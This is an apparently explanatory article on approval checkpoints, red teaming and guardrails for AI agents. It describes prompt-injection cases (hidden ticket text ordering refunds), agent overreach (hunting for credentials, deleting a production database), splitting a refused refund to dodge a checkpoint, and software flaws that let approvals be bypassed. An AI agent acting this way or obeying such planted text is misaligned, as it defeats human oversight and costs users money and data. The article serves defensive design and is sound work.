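# Workflow checkpoints, red teaming and technical guardrails as operational controls for generative AI systems

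## What the three controls are and why output variation matters

A generative AI system is a generative model, such as a large language model, together with the instructions, data sources, tools and software around it. Some systems only write text for a person to read. Others are agents, which carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. Each tool call, such as running a command, sending an email or issuing a refund, has effects outside the conversation. Organisations that run these systems rely on three operational controls. A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where work stops until a named person or rule decides whether it may continue. Red teaming is a structured attempt to make the system fail, so that its owner finds the weaknesses before they cause harm. A guardrail is software outside the main model that checks or limits what the system reads, writes or does while it runs.

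Suppose an online shop uses an AI customer-support agent that reads tickets, drafts replies and issues refunds, taking 10,000 actions a day. Assume, for illustration, that 10 of those actions are seriously wrong, such as a refund to the wrong account or a reply that reveals another customer's address. A checkpoint could hold every refund above $200 until a supervisor approves it. A red team would pose as customers and try to talk the agent into refunds the shop does not owe them. A guardrail could reject any refund larger than the original order, whatever reason the agent gave for it.

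### Where the controls come from

Checkpoints grew out of human supervision of automated machinery. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the "human in the loop" to aviation, where an operator steps in to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential acts; and to machine learning, where people's feedback trains the model further. The approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action while the agent runs, most resembles the weapons case. A release gate comes earlier and holds back a new version until test evidence supports putting it into use. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to people who supervise agents.

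The "red" in red teaming comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice from that game through American Cold War simulations to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. AI developers later borrowed the term, and Majumdar and colleagues argue that they narrowed it too far, to a search for flaws in the model alone. This criticism applies to the support agent, because tests on the model alone would never reveal that the refund tool accepts any account number.

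Guardrails developed from input validation, in which a program rejects malformed or dangerous data before acting on it, and from content moderation on online platforms. Vendors use the word loosely. *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM guide (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), counts company policies and the cleaning of training data as guardrails. It also describes content filters, which fit a narrower sense of the word. A trained model scans inputs and outputs sentence by sentence for abuse or hate speech, and the system blocks what the model flags or replaces it with a notice. This is a classifier guardrail, in which a trained model classifies content or an action as acceptable or not. A fixed-rule guardrail, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted tools, always gives the same result for the same input.

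Checkpoints and guardrails can be hard to tell apart. By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from its developer, Anthropic, describes a setting in which work still stops at the same point, but a classifier instead of the user decides whether the riskier actions can proceed.

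### What the controls have to catch

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user wanted, it misjudges the consequences, planted instructions hijack it, or the model has a goal of its own. Systems that write for people can also fail in two other ways, which are covered first below.

- Harmful content, such as abuse, instructions for a crime, or somebody's personal data in a reply.
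- Factual error. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. The support agent might promise a 60-day return period where the shop allows 30.
- Overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples an agent met a login error and, without asking, began to search configuration files for other credentials.
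- An honest mistake about consequences. The agent treats a shared resource as its own, or a live payment system as a test copy.
- Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the system reads, meant to redirect it from the user's task. A ticket could contain a line in white text that tells the agent to refund the sender's last fifty orders.
- A model that pursues its own aim. Anthropic's article states that the company did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. That is a developer's word about its own products, and it dates from a time when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

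The remedy for all four of Anthropic's cases is to block the action, so the cause matters little at the moment of action. It matters more when counting failures, because some happen by chance and attackers cause others on purpose.

For an agent that handles money, the most likely failures may be routine errors. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through simulated airline customer service and checked the transcripts against four rules, including ones on identity checks and correct transaction amounts. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, and severe violations were rare. The test had only 26 tasks, and another language model did the judging, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness.

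### Why one request can produce different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling. The new token joins the text, and the model scores the next one on the longer text. If z_i is the score of candidate i, its probability is

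p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can often choose. A low T concentrates the probability on the top candidate, and a high T spreads it out.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example of this with a support agent handling a refund request. They use only four candidates and made-up scores to keep the arithmetic short.

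| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At T = 1, the agent responds to the same request by looking up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and denying the customer outright in about two. Halving the temperature reduces denials to roughly one in 1,000 runs but does not eliminate them. (Some software also discards the least likely candidates before the draw, which would remove the denial.) So a system can answer a request well nine times and badly the tenth. If it fails one time in ten, a tester who tries the request nine times has a 39% chance of seeing no failures.

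A different token often changes only the wording of a chat response, but it can change which action an agent takes. The result of that action becomes part of the model's next input, so two runs that first differ by one token can end very differently. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects active records in one run and active or pending records in another, even though the text of the two queries is nearly the same.

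At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, but outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can alter that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one ranks first.

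The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company modified the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. This fix slows the server. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, it increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42. A year later, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the batch effect as a problem in both generated code and prose.

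Repeatable output would make these systems easier to debug but would not make them safe, since an agent could issue the same wrong refund every time it received the same ticket. Customers also word their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, on models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

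### Small probabilities over many uses

If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a Microsoft paper (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), uses the same expression for the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, it comes to about 63%. The support agent has the same p, since 10 of its 10,000 daily actions are seriously wrong. That error rate would look excellent in a demonstration, but the chance of at least one serious error passes 50% by the 693rd action, and a day without one would occur about once in 22,000 days.

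The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If an outdated returns policy gets into the agent's reference material, every refund that depends on it will go wrong, and the errors will arrive together. An average of ten errors a day could mean ten every day, or 3,650 on one day of the year and none on the other 364. The formula describes only the first case; in the second, a test on almost any day would find no errors. Attacks also break the assumption, because an attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works will send it again.

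A single p can also mislead because tasks differ in difficulty. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted each of 87 tasks five times and passed on 19.3% of attempts. If every task had the same 19.3% chance of success, the formula would predict at least one pass on about 66% of the tasks and five passes out of five on almost none (0.03%). Instead, the model's successes were concentrated on particular tasks, and it passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once and 12 (14%) every time. As a general rule, Milletarì and Kundu recommend calculating the probability for each task before averaging, because applying the formula to the overall average gives a different answer.

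Failures can also cluster. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents failed every task in one category at least once in three attempts. A low chance of success on each attempt could produce that result without any fixed blind spot, so it is weaker evidence than the 87 tasks.

The support agent's average of one serious error in 1,000 actions might come entirely from one kind of ticket that makes up 1% of the traffic and goes wrong one time in ten. The chance of at least one serious error in a random mix of 1,000 tickets would still be 63%, but an error would be almost certain if all 1,000 were of the bad kind, and there would be none if they were all of other kinds. A shop could move from one situation to the other overnight if it ran a promotion that drew many requests of one kind.

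### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

A control's performance on such a stream depends on two error rates. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad cases that the control lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable cases that it blocks. The practical effect of these rates depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad before any control acts. For the support agent, the base rate is 0.1%.

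Suppose a guardrail has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These are round numbers for illustration, and measured rates for human reviewers and classifiers are often worse on one or the other. On an ordinary day, the guardrail stops 9 of the 10 bad actions and about 100 of the 9,990 good ones. A supervisor reviewing those 109 stopped actions will find a real problem in about one in twelve. If the base rate rises to 1%, or 100 bad actions a day, the same guardrail stops 90 bad actions and 99 good ones, so nearly half of its alarms are correct.

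A low base rate also makes overall accuracy a useless measure. A control that let everything through would be right 99.9% of the time and would miss all ten serious errors.

Lowering one of the two error rates usually raises the other. Krantz and Jonker describe this trade-off for content filters, where a lower threshold catches more problems but also blocks more safe text. Where to set the threshold depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes. For the support agent, a false alarm delays an honest customer's refund, while a miss can send money to a thief.

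## How an approval checkpoint works

A customer of the online shop writes that a $340 coffee machine arrived broken, and the support agent decides to refund it. The shop requires a supervisor to approve every refund above $200, so this one stops at a checkpoint. The model inside the agent cannot move money itself, so it writes a request that names the refund tool and the values to pass to it (the arguments), here an order number, an account and an amount. Separate software reads the request and runs the tool, and the checkpoint holds the request before the tool runs.

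LangChain's *human in the loop*, part of the documentation for a framework that developers use to build agents, sets out the mechanics. They run roughly like this:

1. The model proposes one or more tool calls.
2. The software compares each call with a policy. Calls that need no approval run at once.
3. If a call does need approval, the software interrupts the run and saves its state, including the work so far and the pending request.
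4. A reviewer sees the request.
5. The reviewer approves the call, edits its arguments, or rejects it with a message to the model. (Some tools exist only to put a question to the user, and there the reviewer just answers.)
6. The software loads the saved state and carries on. An approved call runs. After a rejection, the model reads the message and chooses its next step.

Because the agent's state is saved, the supervisor can answer tomorrow and the agent can resume where it stopped. LangChain requires a storage component for this. When several calls are waiting, the framework combines them into one request, but the reviewer must decide on each call separately. By default, the decisions must arrive in the same order as the calls. If a review screen sorted refunds by amount and returned the decisions in that order, the wrong refunds could be approved.

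A rejection stops one call but does not change the agent's goal. If the supervisor refuses the $340 refund without giving a reason, the model might propose two refunds of $170, and neither would trigger the checkpoint.

The checkpoint is simpler for a system that only writes text. The software puts each finished draft in a queue, and a member of staff sends, edits or discards it. The reviewer reads exactly what the customer will receive, whereas someone approving an action has to work out its effects from a request. An account number in a refund request, for example, does not show whose account it is. Draft reviewers can still miss errors, since a reply that promises a 60-day return period looks fine to anyone who has forgotten that the shop allows 30. The screen also needs to show the recipient and any attachments, because even a correct reply leaks information if it goes to the wrong customer.

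### Six design choices

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems prompt a person for approval while the agent runs. The survey divides the design of an approval request into six choices.

- What the person approves. Most of the 15 systems ask about a single command or call. Others ask about a bundle of related operations, a plan, a set of file changes, or a wider permission that the agent has requested.
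- The granularity, or how far one answer reaches. A reviewer may look at one command, but the answer can cover that command only, every later use of the same tool, or the whole session.
- What triggers the request. Some systems ask before every action. Others ask when a command matches a dangerous pattern or a rule the user wrote, when the estimated risk passes a threshold, or when the agent reports low confidence. The confidence trigger depends on the very model under supervision, so a confidently wrong agent never sets it off.
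- Which responses the reviewer can give. The minimum is allow or refuse. The most common version in production adds memory, usually an "always allow" button. Some systems let the reviewer edit the arguments or attach comments.
- How the system reduces approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. It can remember earlier answers, ask once per plan or session, or ask only about risky actions.
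- How much information the reviewer sees. At one extreme is a bare "Allow this action?". Other systems show the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after comparison of a file, or a summary that expands on demand.

Clicking "always allow" turns a decision about one command into a standing permission. Wang and colleagues judge this the worst of the remedies for approval fatigue for long-term security, because each click expands what the agent can do without asking. How long the permission lasts can vary within one product. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a saved approval for a shell command applies permanently to that command in that project folder, while a saved approval for file edits ends with the session.

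The survey also found that the most informative displays appear with the rarest kinds of request. Users see a file comparison when they approve a file edit and a readable plan when they approve a plan, but the ordinary prompt shows one line of raw command. A shop supervisor probably can't judge that line as a programmer can.

Wang and colleagues single out RTBAS, a research prototype that requests approval only for actions it rates as risky. Its developers reported that it prevented all targeted attacks with a 2% loss in usefulness. None of the 21 production systems had adopted it, so these results come only from controlled experiments.

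Wide adoption of approval prompts is weak evidence that they work. Wang and colleagues argue that companies converged on them because asking people what they intend is more reliable than having any model infer it. That may be right, but prompts are also easy to build and shift some of the responsibility to the user, and either reason would explain the count of 15 out of 21.

### Whole plans, single actions and sandbox boundaries

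Suppose a delivery van catches fire and the supervisor asks the support agent to refund the 12 customers whose parcels were in it and then write to each of them. The shop could put a checkpoint in any of three places.

With plan approval, the supervisor approves or rejects the plan once, before the agent carries it out. The plan shows the purpose and order of the steps, so this is the best moment to notice that the agent has picked the wrong delivery. But the exact calls are not yet known, because the agent still has to look up accounts and amounts. A ticket it reads along the way may also contain a prompt injection. Devin, a coding agent, covers part of this gap by asking for approval of the plan and then for a separate review of the finished code.

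A supervisor who approves each action separately sees 24 prompts, each with its exact arguments. The supervisor can spot a wrong amount, but a wrong list of customers is much harder to notice because each refund looks reasonable alone. The number of prompts grows quickly with the size of the task. Wang and colleagues describe how one instruction to restructure a login module can produce dozens of prompts in Claude Code.

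A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. With boundary approval, the agent works freely inside the sandbox, and an approval prompt appears only when a call would reach outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the figure doesn't show how many harmful actions got past the prompts. Boundary approval also offers no protection against harmful actions inside the sandbox. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, and Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. Boundary approval would not have produced a prompt in this case, because the database was inside the boundary.

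Boundary approval suits a coding agent, which can do hours of useful work on a private copy of the files, better than the support agent, because nearly all of the support agent's useful work affects real customers or money. For the van fire, the shop would do better to have the supervisor approve the plan together with the finished list of accounts and amounts, and then have the software restrict the agent to that list.

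People who work with agents also supervise them outside formal approval prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out plans with it, watched it run and reviewed the result.

### Deny, allow, ask

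No supervisor can review 10,000 actions a day, so an organization needs a rule for which ones reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou fill the lists by sorting actions by reversibility (whether someone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage it does if it is wrong). They present this arrangement as a design pattern and do not measure how many errors it stops.

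Applied to the support agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Damage if wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Nothing to undo | Low | Allow |
| Refund $15 | Only with difficulty | Low | Allow, up to a daily total |
| Refund $340 | Only with difficulty | Moderate | Ask |
| Email 40,000 customers | No | High | Ask, and show the text and the recipient list |
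| Refund more than the order cost | Only with difficulty | Possibly high | Deny |

The two ordinary refunds are equally hard to reverse and differ only in impact. The daily total is there because fifty $15 refunds add up to $750, though none reaches the threshold. Huang and Zhou warn about actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and recommend budget caps, among other limits, to contain them. Reading a ticket changes nothing in the shop's records, but it can let in a prompt injection, so the "low" rating in that row holds only while the controls in the later rows work.

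If 40 refunds a day exceed $200, the supervisor answers about 40 prompts and never sees the other 9,960 actions. The checkpoint cannot stop any of the ten serious errors that fall among those 9,960. For example, it would miss a reply that reveals another customer's address, unless the shop also reviews drafts.

Products check their rules in different orders, which can determine whether a prompt appears. Docker's agent software checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask, according to its documentation. Anthropic gives the order for Claude Code as deny, ask, allow, where the first match decides and a more specific rule gets no priority. Suppose the shop allows all refunds and adds an ask rule for those above $200. Under Docker's order, the $340 refund matches the allow rule first and goes out with no prompt. Docker warns about this in its documentation and advises users to narrow the allow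 rule. Under Claude Code's order, the supervisor gets the prompt. Now suppose the shop asks about all refunds and adds an allow rule for those under $20. Docker's order lets the small refunds through without a prompt, while Claude Code's order produces a prompt for every refund. A team that copies its rules from one product to another should therefore test them again.

Leaving an action off the allow list only gives the reviewer an extra prompt, but leaving one off the deny list can do much more harm if a broad allow rule lets it run without a prompt. Lecture slides from UT Austin make this point about a rule that allows every shell command, and advise students to add allow rules one at a time, only when they can explain why skipping the prompt is safe.

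### A deployed example

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service on which scientists use AI agents to write and run large computations on shared computers. The service has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes and runs commands itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

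The agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without a prompt. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting a computation always triggers a prompt, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The submission prompt is especially important because all the unprompted edits take effect on shared machines when the computation is submitted.

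In one case, the agent had to reproduce the image processing behind the first picture of a black hole, and two runs failed. The agent read the error records and found that three of four software packages had never been built. With the user's approval, it built them and resubmitted the job. The third run finished all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure.

That shows the checkpoint did not hinder a repair. It is weak evidence of whether the checkpoint stops bad actions, because Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves and most users so far have been the developers and their collaborators. The team has not moved any class of action to autopilot, and says it would want evidence that the agent can perform those actions reliably without correction. To gather that evidence, the service records what happens after each failed run.

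### Where the engineering fails

Software can do the wrong thing even when the reviewer made the right decision. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) draws on 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the software then executed, although nothing had changed in between. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it had changed. Advisories record only the flaws that somebody found and reported, so these numbers do not show how common either problem is.

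The simplest mistake is to treat a reviewer's approval of one call as approval of the tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which Alice approves a reply drafted by an agent, and the software records this as permission to send the next message. A prompt injection then makes the agent send Alice's private data before it sends the reply. Because the permission covers any one message, the software lets the data out and then blocks the reply Alice approved. If the approval specifies the exact arguments, the injected call succeeds only if its content is identical to the approved reply.

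Binding an approval to a call's exact arguments is of little use if the reviewer never saw them. An agent might describe a call as "refund for broken coffee machine" while the account number in it belongs to someone else. The review screen should therefore show the contents of the call itself, with the model's description beside them as a comment. If the reviewer edits the amount, the approval must apply to the edited call.

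Arguments can also change after approval. The software may save the approved action, reload it and rebuild it from a conversation record before running it, and a different action can replace it at any of these steps. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) shows that the replacement can keep the right format, tool and even approval number while pointing to a different file or account, so a check of only those features passes it. In experiments on released software, five repairs prevented all 60 of the unwanted effects tested. One way to build such a repair is to store a fingerprint of the exact call at approval, compute it again immediately before execution, and stop if the two differ.

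A fingerprint cannot detect that circumstances have changed since the approval. Suppose the supervisor approves the $340 refund at nine, the customer's bank returns the money at noon, and the agent pays it again at three with exactly the arguments the supervisor saw. Santos-Grueiro proposes that, when the service carries out an action, it should check that the approval is still in force, that it covers this exact effect and that the facts behind it still hold. When his tests left this to the model, all five models mostly went ahead with unauthorised effects if they had no signal that something had changed, even when they could have looked up the change.

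If the software resumes by running a step again from the beginning, anything the step did before the pause happens twice. A lost reply can also lead to duplication, because when the refund call times out, the agent cannot tell whether the payment failed, succeeded or is still under way. The usual protection is an operation key, a unique label for the refund that stays the same on every retry, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) cites a test called LIMBO in which none of 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate. In the same test, the duplication rate was 0.5% where an immediate status check showed that the first attempt had gone through, and 56% where the first attempt was still in progress.

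The key prevents a double payment only if the payment service reserves it as soon as the first request arrives. Retinraj simulated a service that only checks whether a payment with that key has already gone through. The first request passes the check and waits in a queue. When the retry arrives, the service finds no completed payment, so it pays. It then processes the first request and pays again. A status check before the retry prevents this if it correctly returns "pending", but not if out-of-date records make it return "absent".

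An agent that is too cautious about retrying can leave its task undone. Retinraj gave two OpenAI models simulated tasks, such as sending exactly one invoice, in which the first attempt had timed out. When that attempt had failed, the models completed only 39 of 576 tasks, mostly because they did not retry. They completed all 576 when the instructions explained that "exactly one" referred to the final effect and told them how to recover: check the status, wait if the attempt is pending, and retry with the same key if it is absent. Neither set of instructions led to a duplicate. An approval should explicitly cover retries of the same refund under the same key. Otherwise, the agent will either stop or need a second approval for a payment that may already have gone out.

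Saved state also allows a request to wait forever, so the system needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If unanswered refunds are approved automatically after 24 hours, a thief can exploit the rule by submitting a request on a Friday evening. If requests wait without limit, honest customers are delayed too, and the supervisor returns on Monday to a long queue and may be tempted to approve it in bulk. For actions that are hard to undo, it is safer to pass the request to a second reviewer after a set time and refuse it if nobody answers, with a message telling the customer about the delay. If an approval arrives late, the system should check the facts again.

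Finally, the agent must not be able to approve its own work. A shop might allow this by accident if it collects approvals by email and gives the agent access to the same mailbox, or if it keeps the approval rules in a file that the agent can edit. A rule change can take effect quickly. Anthropic notes that a rule the user adds while Claude Code is working applies from the next tool call. Thareja and colleagues require a prompt for writes outside the project folders because a change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents also limits automated approvers. An operator can attach a script that inspects each call, but Anthropic specifies that an "allow" from the script does not skip the deny and ask rules.

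The weakest approval checkpoint is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "ask the supervisor before any large refund". The model decides both which refunds count as large and whether to request approval, so a prompt injection that stops it from requesting approval removes the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues counted 14 layers of written policy in production systems (one product can have several), and 5 of the 14 relied on the model to follow them. The software that runs the refund tool has to enforce the pause for approval, and it should accept approvals only from an account that the agent cannot use.

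## How often human reviewers catch a bad action

Even when a checkpoint pauses at the right moment, it stops a bad action only if the reviewer recognises and refuses it. In several experiments in 2026, reviewers caught between about one in seven and three in five bad actions. Much of this variation probably comes from how the researchers set up the task.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

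*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), an August announcement that a classifier would replace most approval prompts by default for users on individual and team plans, describes the largest of these experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

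The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

With this many sessions, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but the test's set-up leaves more room for doubt. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made that product the default. The testers had no real project at stake, and developers protecting their own work might read more carefully. People who know they are being evaluated may also read more carefully than usual, so the bias could run in either direction. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the same testers refused safe commands, so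 it is hard to tell how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising danger.

The fall from 17% to 5% may be due to fatigue, the obvious explanation, or to differences between testers. Only testers with long sessions could see the dangerous command after 50 prompts, and people who get through 50 prompts may click faster than others from the start. Comparing early and late swaps among testers with equally long sessions would separate the two explanations, but Anthropic does not report that comparison.

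### Seven bad actions in an 18-action day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recorded a much higher catch rate. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Yan compared three permission designs:

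- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people worked with a model that allowed some actions by itself and referred the rest to them.
- 35 people first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. A rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

The people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those who worked with the model blocked 53.9%, and the rule-writers blocked 39.6%. The second figure also measures human judgement, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the people working with it. After adjusting for the differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimated that the rule-writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below that of those who worked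 with the model. Only the 20.1-point gap remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment ended, but the gap was similar (25 points) among the people who joined before then.

The rules blocked so little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which returned the decisions to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "ask" rules also prompted participants about 56 actions to which they had answered "never" in a questionnaire before the simulation, and they approved 24 of these.

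Approval varied a great deal from one action to another:

| Overreach action | Approved by people who judged every action | Approved by people working with the model | Approved by rule-writers who saw a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
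| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which a traveller might well want. Yan counted it as overreach even if the participant wanted it, so some people approved it out of preference rather than by mistake. Excluding the airport call, the people who judged every action blocked about 68% of the overreach. They also let through 94.1% of the required actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

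Neither experiment shows why people did so much better in Yan's simulation than in Anthropic's study, but three differences may explain it. First, Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and seven of the 18 actions were bad, so an attentive person would soon learn to expect another. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Second, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Third, Yan's participants only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers were also coding, and the prompts interrupted that work. The supervisor at the online shop, who approves 40 refunds a day between other duties and rarely sees a bad one, has readable prompts like Yan's participants but otherwise works more like Anthropic's testers.

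In one of Yan's results, fewer prompts did not lead to better judgement. The rule-writers saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved overreach more readily. Perhaps people who have chosen "ask" feel that the precaution is already in place, though Yan's data cannot show the reason. People reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so a supervisor's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach gets past them.

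### Approval on real projects

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 asks for something seriously wrong, a perfect reviewer with no other objections would approve 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do read and object when they see a whole proposal. But a user can reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, so neither the 3% rejection rate for prompts nor the 39% rate for plans measures how often reviewers catch bad actions.

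Many users have also removed permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 43% have a rule that allows a whole interpreter, such as Python, which lets the agent run practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Self-reports from developers are consistent with this. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they often did so. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code,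 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues note that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, so these approvals were not necessarily mistakes.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may have moved their attention from approval prompts to the agent's running output, which 57% said they watched. They also cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent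 more often. Watching and interrupting can work when an agent spends ten minutes going in the wrong direction, but it would not help the shop, where the agent can issue a wrong refund in a single call.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing them to choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People seem to focus on requests that look risky, which is sensible but gives little protection against a harmful request that looks routine.

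*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision (a few reports involved both). Missing prompts therefore played a part more than twice as often as poor ones. However, 105 out of 290 cannot serve as a miss rate, because people rarely publish a report about a deletion they refused in time, and only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. The others describe a demonstrated attack or a flaw with no demonstrated damage.

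### Checking finished work

A reviewer often judges a result after the agent has produced it, like the member of staff who reads the support agent's drafts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

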